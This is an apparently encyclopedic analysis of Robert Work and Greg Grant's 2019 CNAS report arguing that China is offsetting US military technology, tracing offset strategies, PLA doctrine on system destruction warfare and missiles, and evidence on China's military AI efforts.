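# Robert Work and Greg Grant's "Beating the Americans at Their Own Game" (2019)

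## The report, its authors and the idea of an offset strategy

In June 2019 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published a report by Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, and Greg Grant, his former special assistant at the Pentagon. *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* argues that for about two decades China has followed a patient, well-funded plan to eliminate the technological lead on which American military power rests. China aims first to match the United States in guided munitions (missiles, bombs and shells that steer to their target) and the networks that direct them, and then to pull ahead using artificial intelligence.

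Work and Grant infer this plan from what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has written, bought and built. They acknowledge that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims this way. Their confidence varies. In the introduction, they treat the plan as a possibility that any objective assessment must at least consider, but later they write flatly that the Chinese "decided to develop an offset strategy".

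CNAS, which Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded in 2007, takes no institutional positions, so the argument is Work and Grant's alone. It concerns an idea that both men had spent years promoting inside the government. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a study from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, traces Work's career. He served 27 years in the Marine Corps, where he trained as an artillery officer, and retired as a colonel in 2001. He then joined a think tank that had helped design war games against a fictional great power modeled on a rising China. He became under secretary of the Navy in 2009, ran CNAS for a year, and was deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-highest post, from May 2014 to July 2017. Grant wrote speeches for three defense secretaries before Work became his boss, according to Manea's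 *Interview with Greg Grant* (2025).

### Atomic shells against Soviet numbers

An offset strategy is a long-term plan to cancel a rival's main military advantage by competing on different terms instead of matching it. Work and Grant use the Cold War to explain the idea. The Soviet Union's advantage then was numerical. In the early 1950s, according to Gentile and colleagues, it had nearly three times the conventional ground forces of the United States and its key allies. President Dwight Eisenhower believed that tripling the American force in Europe would cripple the economy, and the European allies could not or would not make up the difference.

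Eisenhower had a lead in nuclear weapons, so he kept a smaller military and armed it with missiles, rockets and artillery shells that carried low-yield atomic warheads, for use on the battlefield if the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, invaded. Work and Grant call this America's First Offset Strategy.

The threat worked only as long as the Soviet Union could not make the same threat in return. By the early 1970s, in the CNAS account, the Soviet nuclear arsenal was as powerful as the American one, and an atomic shell fired at a tank column might start a nuclear exchange that neither side could stop. Few people could believe that an American president would order such a strike. The Soviets had also added thousands of tanks, armored carriers, aircraft and guns as good as NATO's to an army that was already larger. Gentile and colleagues show that doubts about the strategy had begun much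 earlier. John F. Kennedy attacked it before his election in 1960 because it left a president little choice in any crisis short of nuclear war. The Army reorganized its combat divisions to fight on an atomic battlefield but abandoned the scheme by the early 1960s.

### Assault Breaker and the battle network

In the late 1970s, Harold Brown, defense secretary under President Jimmy Carter, and William Perry, his head of research and engineering, concluded that NATO needed a new way to deter an attack. Some of the groundwork had been laid before they took office. A Pentagon planning program had considered and rejected a new family of nuclear weapons, studied the use of guided munitions in Vietnam and the Middle East, and in 1975 recommended conventional weapons capable of "near zero miss". Planners reasoned that conventional weapons this accurate could in most cases do the job for which they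 had wanted nuclear ones. In 1976 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed a system for striking Warsaw Pact forces while they were still far from the front. Soviet doctrine called for successive waves of ground forces, each ready to exploit the gains of the one before. If NATO could break up the later waves before they arrived, its defenders might hold against the first.

In 1978 Perry directed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, to join the pieces together and show that they worked. The resulting program, Assault Breaker, demonstrated on a small scale in 1982 what American planners now call a battle network, the linked sensors, command systems and weapons that find, choose and strike targets. Work and Grant divide such a network into grids, and their notes to the CNAS report match each grid to a piece of Assault Breaker.

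- The sensor grid observes the battlefield. An airborne radar called Pave Mover stood for it, looking deep behind the front for armored forces.
- The command grid (in full, command, control, communications and intelligence) makes sense of what the sensors see, decides what effect the commander wants, and sends out orders. A ground processing station stood for it. Its designers had adapted it from a project known as BETA, an early attempt to fuse battlefield information and pass target locations to missile units in near-real time.
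- The effects grid carries out the orders. Missiles stood for it, carrying smaller guided munitions designed to kill tanks.

Work and Grant add a fourth grid, for sustainment and regeneration, which keeps the other three running during combat. The 1982 Assault Breaker demonstration did not include it, which is understandable in a trial. The demonstration therefore could not show whether the network would keep working while an enemy shot at it and jammed it, as a real network must.

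It still impressed the Soviet General Staff. Soviet officers called such networks reconnaissance-strike complexes and concluded that a military-technical revolution had begun, in which accurate conventional weapons could have battlefield effects comparable to those of tactical nuclear weapons. The United States had therefore recovered much of what it lost when the nuclear threat stopped being believable. Work and Grant credit this Second Offset Strategy with helping to end the Cold War without a major NATO buildup.

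Work told Muradian (2018), in *CNAS’ Work on China’s Strategy to Offset US Military Advantages*, that the Pentagon revealed guided munitions and battle networks to the Soviets through Assault Breaker but said nothing about stealth aircraft, which it wanted to save as a surprise for the first day of a war. His rule for offset strategies is to reveal some capabilities to deter an adversary and conceal others for use in a war.

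NATO never had to use any of this against the Soviet army. The first large trial was the Gulf War of 1991, against an Iraqi army with Russian and Chinese weapons and training in Soviet doctrine. Five weeks of bombing preceded a ground war that lasted 100 hours and ended in a rout. Only 8 percent of the conventional weapons the United States used were guided, but according to Work and Grant, armies everywhere, including China's, understood at once that warfare had changed. They date the start of China's own plan to the years just after the war.

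Only 8 percent of the weapons were guided, which is also a reason for some caution about how much the war proved. Later researchers, whom Gentile and colleagues cite, emphasized the structural weakness of the Iraqi army and the coalition's unity, leadership and supply. Perry himself gave offset strategies a fairly modest place in the Cold War. In a 1997 remark that Manea quotes in *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence* (2018), he grouped them with containment and deterrence as parts of a "holding strategy" that did not change the geopolitical conditions.

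### The Third Offset Strategy

The numbered series of offsets is largely a later invention. Nobody in Eisenhower's administration spoke of a First Offset, and Gentile and colleagues call the terms ahistorical. Work credits the idea of a third offset to Paul Kaminski, who had led the development of stealth technology under Perry. In a talk posted online in January 2014, Kaminski described two times the United States had used technology to offset Soviet strengths. Work watched the talk shortly before he returned to the Pentagon, and then asked Kaminski, Perry and other veterans of the 1970s effort how they had done it.

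The Third Offset Strategy was Work's attempt to repeat their success, this time against China and Russia. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched it in November 2014 as the Defense Innovation Initiative. It started from the premise that both countries, especially China, were reaching parity with the United States in guided munitions and battle networks. Work's team thought parity was dangerous because, as Grant explained to Manea in 2025, a war over Taiwan would be "an away game" for the United States. China could mass its forces near its own coast, while the Americans would have to bring theirs across the Pacific and crowd them onto a limited number of airfields and ports. The Americans could therefore expect to be outnumbered, and would need better weapons than China's to avoid being the weaker side.

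Work's proposed remedy was to put artificial intelligence and autonomous machines into every part of the battle network. Machines could sort sensor data and pick out targets faster than people, and a more autonomous network might keep fighting after an enemy had begun to disable it. "It was a hypothesis. We didn't know," Work told Muradian, though he thought the hypothesis was sound.

An article from NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, called the Third Offset substantially a technology strategy, despite official denials, and doubted that autonomy and AI would give the United States a lasting advantage. Gentile and colleagues judged it more favorably, by a different standard. Their key finding is that it was less a military strategy for offsetting Chinese and Russian gains than "a mechanism for intellectual change" within the Pentagon. In 2014 the White House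 still resisted describing China as an adversary. By 2018 the National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main planning document, made competition between states its primary concern, ahead of terrorism, and named AI and autonomy among the important technologies.

The RAND researchers concede that they cannot prove a direct link between Work's campaign and that document, and they relied heavily on interviews with participants, including Work and Grant. They also say that the short-lived Third Offset produced no set of capabilities that offset those of China and Russia. Work's own figures support this assessment. He told Muradian that in the 2016 and 2017 budgets he and his colleagues moved about $20 billion into advanced capabilities, less than 1 percent of a $3 trillion defense program. He did not think this was enough.

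Grant has since replied to unnamed critics who complained that the Third Offset was not a real military strategy. He told Manea that it was never meant to be one: "It was a competitive strategy, not a military strategy." He meant a deliberate effort to organize the Pentagon for a long technical contest with a particular rival, rather than a plan for winning a war. His position is close to that of RAND, whose study uses the phrase "competitive strategy" in its preface. The distinction does not answer the harder criticism that a technical competition should eventually produce weapons and units. By 2018, Work himself was still waiting for major changes of that kind.

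### Turning the question around

That impatience shaped the talk that grew into the 2019 report. Work gave it at CNAS's annual conference in June 2018, about a year after he left office, and described it to Muradian the same day. Under the Third Offset, he had asked how the United States could offset Chinese capabilities. In the talk, he "flipped the script" and asked what would follow if China were already offsetting the United States.

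The change was partly an admission by Work that he might have been wrong to speak of a third offset at all, because the phrase suggested that the Americans were ahead and had time to prepare their next move. He compared the United States to a racehorse that believes it has an enormous lead while two rivals run close behind, saving their strength. He wanted the Pentagon to act like a political candidate who campaigns as if he were losing.

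Most of the report's structure was already in the talk. Work described a Chinese progression from technological inferiority through parity to superiority, and listed five means China was using: espionage, attacks on the American battle network, striking first with long-range missiles, secret weapons, and AI. He also reasoned as the report does, saying that China does not call its policy an offset strategy but that one can see a coherent strategy in its investments, its training and the forces it fields.

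He was more cautious than the report's title suggests. He thought the United States was behind in certain areas but not overall, "yet", and that its margin was shrinking. He told people who were alarmed after the talk that he still had great faith in the American forces and agreed with the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff that they held an advantage over any potential adversary. In the same interview he called China a technological competitor "every bit as good as us". These remarks can be reconciled because they differ in scope. He judged China to be very close to parity in guided munitions and battle networks, but thought the United States was still ahead in military power as a whole.

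Work and Grant also stretch the American idea of an offset by applying it to China. Eisenhower, Brown and Perry used technology to avoid a contest of numbers. A weaker China looking for ways to defeat American forces without equaling their equipment would be doing something similar, except that it would be avoiding a contest of technology. But a China that seeks parity in guided munitions, and then a lead in AI, is trying to win the contest in which the United States is strongest. That is closer to matching and overtaking a rival than to competing on different terms, but Work and Grant call both approaches offsets.

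## How the authors say China is offsetting American military technology

Work and Grant treat the two approaches as stages of one plan, in which China avoids competing on technology until it is strong enough to win. They trace the plan to the Gulf War and say two later humiliations made it urgent.

### From the Gulf War to Belgrade

In 1993 President Jiang Zemin directed the PLA to prepare for "local wars under high technology conditions". Chinese planners assumed that such wars would be limited in area, length and aims, and dominated by guided weapons. According to CNAS, they also concluded from the bombing of Iraq that China would have to strike hard at the start of a war, because an enemy that could bomb accurately at any hour and in any weather would give it little chance to recover the initiative.

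Jiang did not name the likely enemy, but Work and Grant think it was obviously the United States. That may be too simple, since Wuthnow (2026), in *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA*, a briefing from the US National Defense University, lists only Taiwan as the primary opponent in the 1993 strategy and adds the United States in 2004. Still, the two opponents were hard to separate, because Jiang's strategists already thought China ill-prepared for a conflict with the United States over Taiwan, according to Burke, Gunness and colleagues in *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a RAND study.

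In 1996 China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in response. According to the CNAS paper, the PLA could not track the ships, let alone stop them. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Serbia, five American guided bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese and wounding another 20 people. The CIA had chosen the target and meant to hit a Yugoslav procurement agency on the same street. Washington apologized and blamed incorrect coordinates. The Chinese rejected the apology because they did not believe the American battle network could make such a mistake.

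Work and Grant argue that anger over these events led China's leaders to speed up an existing plan. The events also showed how far behind the PLA was. Its sensors could not find distant targets, its command systems could not combine data from different sensors, and most of its weapons were unguided or had only crude guidance.

### Three phases and the money behind them

Work and Grant write that, "with the benefit of hindsight", it seems evident that PLA leaders recognized in the mid-1990s that they were in a long technical competition and would have to pursue it in phases. In the first phase, China would compete from inferiority, and its military writers would study how a weaker force could beat a more advanced one. In the second, it would reach parity and have a better chance of deterring the United States from intervening near the Chinese coast. In the third, it would gain superiority.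 The PLA could then move beyond the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, and push American forces back to the second, which includes Guam, or farther.

Work and Grant reconstructed the phases themselves, and Work's dating of the second is especially loose. He told Muradian that the Chinese probably expected parity by 2020. His reasoning was that President Xi Jinping had ordered the PLA to be ready to fight by then, and would not have done so if he thought it was technologically inferior. But leaders also set deadlines to push forces that are not ready.

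CNAS reports that China's annual defense spending rose by at least 620 percent in real terms between 1996 and 2015, an average of 11 percent a year. The two figures are consistent, since a 620 percent rise brings spending to 7.2 times its 1996 level, and 11 percent annual growth over 19 years multiplies it by about 7.3.

A country that is getting richer can spend more on its forces for many reasons, so rapid growth in China's military budget does not by itself reveal a strategy. The budget also started from a low base and is still well below the American one. For 2026, Wuthnow puts China's official budget at $281 billion, and the total with off-budget items at more than $350 billion, against $901 billion for the United States. Work and Grant base their argument mainly on what the money bought, which they sort into five lines of effort. Four aim to reach parity with the United States and exploit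 it, and the fifth, artificial intelligence, is meant to move China ahead.

The CNAS paper aims to describe China's strategy. Work's proposals for answering it come from two 2018 interviews, one with Muradian in June and one in October that Strategic Studies Quarterly published in 2019 as *China's Competitive Strategy*.

### Espionage and civil-military fusion

Work says stolen designs save China time. He cites a study by Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's former chief weapons buyer, which found that China and the United States took about the same time for development and production engineering on a new fighter. China saved time earlier, in research and prototype work, by taking American data. Work told Strategic Studies Quarterly that this was why China kept fielding weapons sooner than the Pentagon expected. Work and Grant discuss espionage alongside civil-military fusion, the Chinese policy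 of sharing technology and skills between civilian industry and the armed forces.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) offers the most thorough challenge to this claim. It compares two attempts to copy a rival's best weapon. Germany had little access to British know-how but took only three to five years to match HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship that made all others obsolete in 1906. China had far more help in copying American stealth fighters. Its hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes of data, including fighter designs. It also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia and acquired aviation technology from Russia and Israel. Yet some twenty years after the work began, its J-20 fighter still had underpowered engines and features on its sides and rear that made it easier to detect.

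Their explanation is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and has about 300,000 now, all of which must work together. Much of the knowledge this requires is tacit, meaning that engineers and skilled workers learn it through experience and cannot fully write it down. On a stealth aircraft, three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the design. Soviet spies once learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to make them. By the same reasoning, complexity limits what civil-military fusion can achieve. Carmakers could switch to building aircraft engines in the First World War, but few civilian factories today have tools or skills suited to building a stealth fighter.

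Some evidence also supports Work. *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says China quieted its nuclear submarines in roughly half the time the Americans and Soviets had needed. China tended to be slower in other advanced technologies, so CSIS thought it reasonable to ask whether espionage had helped. This is suggestive, but it is inferred from speed alone. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, attributes most of the PLA's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, which can include legal purchases and licenses as well as theft.

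Neither Kendall nor Gilli and Gilli find that theft shortens the later stages of development. They differ over the earlier stages, because Gilli and Gilli think China still had to experiment and build prototypes extensively for the J-20. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, that having foreign designs is much better than not having them, but that people had exaggerated how much they help.

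The J-20 example is also dated. Wuthnow counts more than 140 of the aircraft across all five of China's regional commands, and says the PLA, which relied mostly on foreign technology in the 1990s and 2000s, now imports very little. China can now produce the J-20 in quantity, but that doesn't mean it equals the American F-22. Even with a good copy, China would still have to learn how to use it. Maj. Derek Ecklebe of the US Air Force says in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) that Chinese assessments of American stealth often differ from how the United States actually operates it.

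An early Chinese attack would depend chiefly on missiles, so fighters may be the wrong test for the strategy Work describes. Testimony from 2014, published as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, lists missiles among the few fields in which China's own applied research was already good enough to build modern weapons. If so, China could threaten American bases and ships without having mastered the stealth fighter. When Gady raised a version of this objection, Mauro Gilli called it valid but said that China's purchases of carriers, fighters and submarines suggested it did not think missiles were enough.

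Work's proposal for dealing with espionage was his least specific. He wanted "concrete actions" to deter it but did not list any. He thought contractors had become better at stopping intruders from removing data, and worried more about the computers inside weapons and other equipment. As a warning, he told Muradian about a hacker who broke into a casino's systems through the thermometer in its lobby aquarium and stole the database of its biggest gamblers.

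### System destruction warfare

The PLA calls a battle network an operational system and sees modern war as a clash between two such systems. System destruction warfare means winning by disabling the enemy's system instead of destroying its forces one by one. A fleet that has lost its sensors and communications may still have all its missiles, but its crews no longer know where to aim them.

Work thought the PLA had prepared for this in great detail. He told Strategic Studies Quarterly that China had some form of electronic warfare for every node and link in the American network, and that he suspected it also had cyberweapons against military equipment. He told Muradian about the PL-17, an air-to-air missile with a range of perhaps 200 miles, built to shoot down the radar aircraft and tankers that usually stay well behind the fighting.

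This part of Work and Grant's case has strong support in Chinese military writing and does not depend on their offset theory. Burke and colleagues trace the idea through PLA doctrine. The 1999 operational manual included strikes on key nodes, and in 2005 the PLA credited President Hu Jintao with telling it to master "system-of-systems operations" against an advanced enemy's networks. Since 2015, official guidance has described war as a confrontation between such systems. Wuthnow, drawing on an earlier RAND study of Chinese texts, lists four kinds of target.

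- **The flow of information.** The PLA would disrupt or destroy key data links and network sites.
- **The essential elements.** It would disrupt and paralyze functions such as command, reconnaissance, firepower and supply.
- **The operational architecture.** It would destroy the physical nodes that perform those functions.
- **The time sequence.** It would slow or break the cycle in which an enemy finds a target, decides to strike, attacks and checks the result.

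According to the theory, an enemy whose system stops working loses the will and ability to resist. The theory also assumes that China's own system keeps working, which is a large assumption. Work conceded that Chinese networks had the same kinds of vulnerability as American ones, and that he could not say whose were worse. Wuthnow judges that the PLA now has the ideas, organization and technology in place, but he doubts its command culture. Its officers have little experience working with other services and are used to micromanagement and decisions by consensus. Much of the PLA's power would also fall off with distance from the mainland. The PLA has not tried any of this in a major war, since its last one was in 1979.

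Work's main response was a training program like those of the 1980s, when American units trained against mock enemies who fought by Soviet methods at the Army's National Training Center and in the Air Force's Red Flag exercises. He wanted an opposing force that specialized in attacking networks and would try to bring down the American network in every exercise. He told Muradian that deterrence would be stronger if the units could fight through the attack, and that the Pentagon would have to find another way to operate if they could not. He did not think the American military understood Chinese doctrine the way it had once understood Soviet doctrine.

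Work also wanted equipment that was harder to knock out. The Air Force had decided to cancel its replacement for JSTARS, a large aircraft that tracks ground targets by radar, and he took this as the first sign that the service was serious. A large aircraft packed with sensors is an obvious target for a missile like the PL-17. Work expected a mix of smaller crewed and uncrewed systems to take over JSTARS's job, so that losing any one of them would matter less.

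### Attacking effectively first

An attack on the network would be most useful if missiles arrived at the same time. Work and Grant say that China has built an arsenal of long-range precision missiles to get through American defenses in the opening stages of a war. Work used the Battle of Okinawa in 1945 to show what such an attack could do, treating Japan's kamikaze aircraft as early guided missiles steered by pilots.

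By his figures, Japan launched 2,800 kamikazes against what he called the best naval defenses on the planet, and 14 percent, or 392 aircraft, got through. He put the losses at 34 ships sunk and 368 damaged, or 402 in all, with 10,000 sailors killed or wounded. The number of ships sunk or damaged is close to the number of aircraft that got through, which would require nearly every one of those aircraft to have struck a different ship. The defenders stopped 86 percent of the attackers but still suffered heavy losses, because the number of hits depends on the size of the attack as well as the quality of the defense.

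Work told Muradian that an American fleet entering the western Pacific would now face a much more formidable threat than the kamikazes at Okinawa. Those attacks were spread over nearly three months, whereas a missile force can concentrate its fire on a few targets at once. But the 14 percent figure is not a forecast, because modern missiles are far faster than kamikazes and face defenses that did not exist in 1945.

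Work explained to Strategic Studies Quarterly why China chose ballistic missiles as its main striking weapon. They cost less to build and maintain than a first-class air force, their crews need less training, and they are hard to shoot down. Adding range to a missile is also easier than adding it to an aircraft, and a side that can "out stick" its opponent, as Work puts it, can fire before the opponent gets close enough to reply. Missiles also make surprise easier. A large air attack requires tankers, stocks of fuel and bombs, and many aircraft gathered in one place, all of which an enemy may notice, while crews can drive missile launchers to their firing points under cover of a planned exercise.

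China also benefited from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which it had never signed. The treaty barred the United States from having land-based missiles with ranges from 500 kilometers up to a limit that covered most regional targets. It ended in August 2019, two months after the CNAS report came out, and the United States tested a longer-range missile that month, according to Business Insider. But the American Foreign Policy Council (2024), a Washington think tank, judged that China still had a significant advantage in conventional missiles and a lead in hypersonic ones, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight.

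Work believes that guided weapons favor whoever fires first because an early advantage compounds. Suppose two sides have 100 launchers each, and every launcher that fires destroys half an enemy launcher on average. The side that fires first destroys 50. The enemy fires its remaining 50 and destroys 25. The first side then fires its remaining 75 and leaves the enemy with about 12. Each side therefore has a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if neither wants a war. Work told Strategic Studies Quarterly that this makes crises less stable and is one way deterrence could fail.

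He did not think both sides were equally tempted to strike first in practice. He found it hard to imagine the United States launching a surprise attack on China, so he expected American forces to "take the first punch" and wanted them trained to survive it and go on the offensive immediately. He also wanted longer-range weapons, including a Tomahawk cruise missile that could hit ships, a longer-range version of the Air Force's stealthy JASSM missile, and hypersonic weapons. CSIS's *The Next Offset* later made similar recommendations, and also called for attack submarines, cheap underwater drones, and fewer large surface ships.

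These remedies have opposite effects on China's incentive to strike first. American missiles that can destroy Chinese launchers give China another reason to use the launchers before it loses them, while dispersed forces that are hard to destroy reduce what China would gain from a first strike. Work recommended both without discussing the tension between them.

The war in Ukraine also complicates his claim that guided weapons favor the attacker. Grant, who spent two years visiting Ukrainian frontline units, told Manea in 2025 that it had become nearly impossible for either army to mass troops and break through, because drones find and destroy any concentration within minutes. On land, accurate weapons have therefore helped defenders. This may not hold at the start of a Pacific war, when the first targets would be airfields, which cannot move. But China would have to mass ships to invade Taiwan,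 and they would be exposed much like the armored columns in Ukraine.

### Assassin's mace weapons

"Assassin's mace" is a Chinese term for a weapon expected to be decisive against a stronger enemy. Work and Grant apply it to capabilities that China keeps secret until war so that it can attack in ways the United States has not prepared for. They compare these capabilities to the Pentagon's "black" programs.

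Work used the term "assassin's mace" more broadly in his interview with Strategic Studies Quarterly. He said China had revealed some of these weapons, such as the DF-21D, a ballistic missile meant to hit aircraft carriers, and an interceptor that can destroy satellites. He presumed that China had shown them to discourage American intervention, much as the Pentagon had revealed Assault Breaker as a deterrent. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank, likewise concluded that China had selectively disclosed information about advanced weapons for strategic effect.

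The evidence for the hidden weapons is necessarily thinner. Work cited an instruction from Xi to conceal "the sharpest weapons of the state", but otherwise he reasoned by analogy that because the United States has secret programs, it must assume that China does too. He admitted that Americans would learn for certain who was ahead only in a war. The assumption is sensible for planning, but it cannot show that China's secret programs are large or good, or that they belong to an offset strategy, because any major military power would probably have some.

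When someone asked Work for the worst surprise he could think of, he suggested a Chinese defense that stopped 80 percent of torpedoes. The United States counts on its superiority under water, and against such a defense its submarines would need five times as many torpedoes to score the same number of hits. His precedent was Japan's Long Lance torpedo. The US Navy did not know about its extraordinary range, and it caused the Americans trouble in the South Pacific for two years.

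Nobody can design a countermeasure to a weapon they don't know about, so Work proposed training forces to expect surprise, recover from it and improvise. He also thought some weapons on both sides would fall short of expectations. The Sparrow and Sidewinder air-to-air missiles hit far fewer targets over Vietnam than the United States had predicted, and a Chinese weapon kept secret until the first day of a war would not have been tested in combat.

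## Artificial intelligence in the strategy, and what the evidence shows

In Work and Grant's account, China intends to use artificial intelligence to move beyond parity. The fifth line of effort that their CNAS report attributes to China is to become the world leader in AI and then use the technology to gain military superiority.

Work told Muradian in June 2018 that the United States was the first country to fight with guided munitions and battle networks, and that the advantage lasted about 20 years. He said China expects AI to start another military-technical revolution and wants to be the first mover this time. It would do this through a "massive infusion" of AI, autonomous vehicles and swarms (large groups of drones that coordinate with one another).

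Work and Grant also think that China can afford such a race. At its height, the Soviet economy was roughly 40 percent the size of the American one, while China's had reached about 63 percent by 2017. Work and Grant warn that China might also match American technology, which the Soviets never did.

One weakness in the comparison with guided munitions is that the American lead lasted partly because nobody was in a position to challenge it. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and most Chinese weapons were still unguided or crudely guided at the end of that decade. Whichever country moves first in AI will face a rich rival already working on the same technology, so its lead may be much shorter.

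### The goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030

Work told Strategic Studies Quarterly in October 2018 that China had a national plan to catch up with the United States in AI technologies by 2020, move ahead by 2025 by concentrating on practical applications, and become the unchallenged world leader by 2030. He thought China had already reached the 2020 goal, with "broad parity" in computer vision, machine learning and natural language processing.

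Work gave no measurements to support his judgment about parity, and in the same answer he said it was difficult to tell who was ahead. During the Cold War, the United States could count an adversary's forces by satellite. AI is hidden inside command systems and weapons, and Work thought its full capabilities would become clear only when someone used it. His judgment therefore applies to the underlying technology, and is little evidence of how well a Chinese missile or command post would work.

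The 2025 date has passed, and China has not taken the lead. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) call China's AI world-class but say it trails the United States in the most advanced models. They still consider China competitive in large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

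None of this measures military use. An army can have access to an excellent model and still fail to fit it into its weapons and staff work. Probasco and colleagues likewise warn that the lead of US companies does not guarantee that the US military will be better at using AI.

### What the PLA means by intelligentized warfare

Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for a coming form of war in which AI is as central as information technology is now. In 2020 Xi described the PLA's modernization as a sequence of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), examines how PLA authors understand intelligentization. Mechanization supplies enough modern weapons, and informatization links them and collects digital data from them. Intelligentization then uses AI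 to manage that data, automate weapons and speed up decisions.

Some Chinese statements come close to Work and Grant's account. Wang and colleagues report that Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 that the strategy seeks to create "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". Fu openly states an ambition to be superior, so it doesn't have to be inferred from budgets, but this is one professor's article rather than a war plan.

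American officials read China's aims in a similar way. The Department of War's latest annual report on China's military, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), says that China expects the next revolution in military affairs to come with intelligentized warfare. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes the passage.

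The Chinese sources differ from Work and Grant on timing. The PLA aims to become a world-class force by the middle of the century, about 20 years after the 2030 goal that Work cites. That goal comes from a national technology plan. A country could lead the world in AI research by 2030 and still need many years to rebuild its armed forces around AI.

Work and Grant list AI separately from system destruction warfare, but Probasco and colleagues describe a PLA concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", that joins the two. AI helps find the weak points in an enemy's network so that the PLA can strike them. Used this way, AI would be useful to China well before it produced any general superiority.

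### What PLA researchers write about

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. They drew on 16 academic journals in which PLA researchers publish, as well as military newspapers, state television and officers' public statements. Most of the research concerned the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. PLA researchers were working on ways to recognize radar jamming, track ships, guide missiles in the last part of their flight, and predict whether an approaching drone was on an attack or reconnaissance mission.

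Two authors from an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, described how the steps might fit together in a system they compared to one that dispatches orders. Commanders would list the targets without choosing the weapons. Software would compare what each available weapon could do and how much damage it would probably cause, then assign the strikes.

The RAND researchers found many reports of Chinese units using AI to manage warehouses and supplies. But they found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications of using AI to speed up combat decisions or to get groups of machines to fight together, with no concrete applications or publicized results. They mention a January 2026 program on state television in which university researchers tested software that let one operator control more than 200 drones. That demonstration doesn't show that a combat unit could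 do the same while an enemy jams its signals.

The lack of published results is only weak evidence that the PLA has nothing to show. An army will discuss a smart warehouse more readily than a targeting system, and Wang and colleagues note that Chinese media rarely cover tactical uses in comparable depth. The researchers could often read only the abstracts of journal articles and had no reliable way to tell which articles mattered to the PLA. They also warn that academic journals may not reflect what units do in practice.

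Chinese experts have had their own doubts for years. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) drew on 59 articles that PLA officers, defense engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022 about the difficulty of developing and fielding military AI. Wang and colleagues found that several problems still troubled PLA authors in 2024 and 2025.

- **Data.** Military AI has to learn from examples, and the PLA has few from complex air combat or from under water. Its researchers propose collecting more in exercises, generating artificial data, and designing software that can learn from less.
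- **Officers.** The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", meaning that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Many PLA authors now want training in AI as well.
- **Deception and error.** An enemy could feed false signals, maps or videos to Chinese systems. Even without an enemy, AI may invent facts, or trap its users in an "information cocoon" where they see only the options it presents.

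The PLA's problems with its officers give it a special reason to want AI. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs* by the three CSET researchers, says that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and may be tempted to use software to make up for inexperienced officers. But an officer who cannot judge a situation will also have trouble recognizing bad advice from a machine.

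Wang and colleagues thought the AI of late 2025 was well suited to identifying and classifying targets, but too brittle for many tactical decisions. AI has improved a lot since then. Better general models will help with reasoning and planning, but they cannot supply the combat data that the PLA lacks.

### What the PLA is trying to buy

Purchasing records show more directly what the PLA wants. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, in which the PLA invited companies in 2023 and 2024 to bid for work. They used keyword searches and a language model to find the documents, then read many themselves. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict social unrest and political tension from news and social media.

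The researchers saw the PLA focus persistently on using AI to find American ships and submarines and to counter American satellites. This is good evidence for part of Work and Grant's argument, because the PLA is directing AI at areas where the United States is strongest. It does not settle whether the PLA is following a long-term plan to move ahead, since any force preparing to fight the US Navy would want to know where its ships are.

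Most of the contracts were small, and many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver. The researchers take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting rapidly and expects many projects to fail. They found no requests for major weapons, and their collection excludes classified documents. The requests also do not show whether any supplier produced something that worked.

In their essay, the same researchers write more confidently that "the PLA is delivering", but they give as an example drone swarms that it "is developing", which does not show that it has delivered them. Their longer study supports the narrower claim that the PLA is experimenting widely, and in it they acknowledge that they cannot tell how far the PLA has succeeded in adopting what it asked for.

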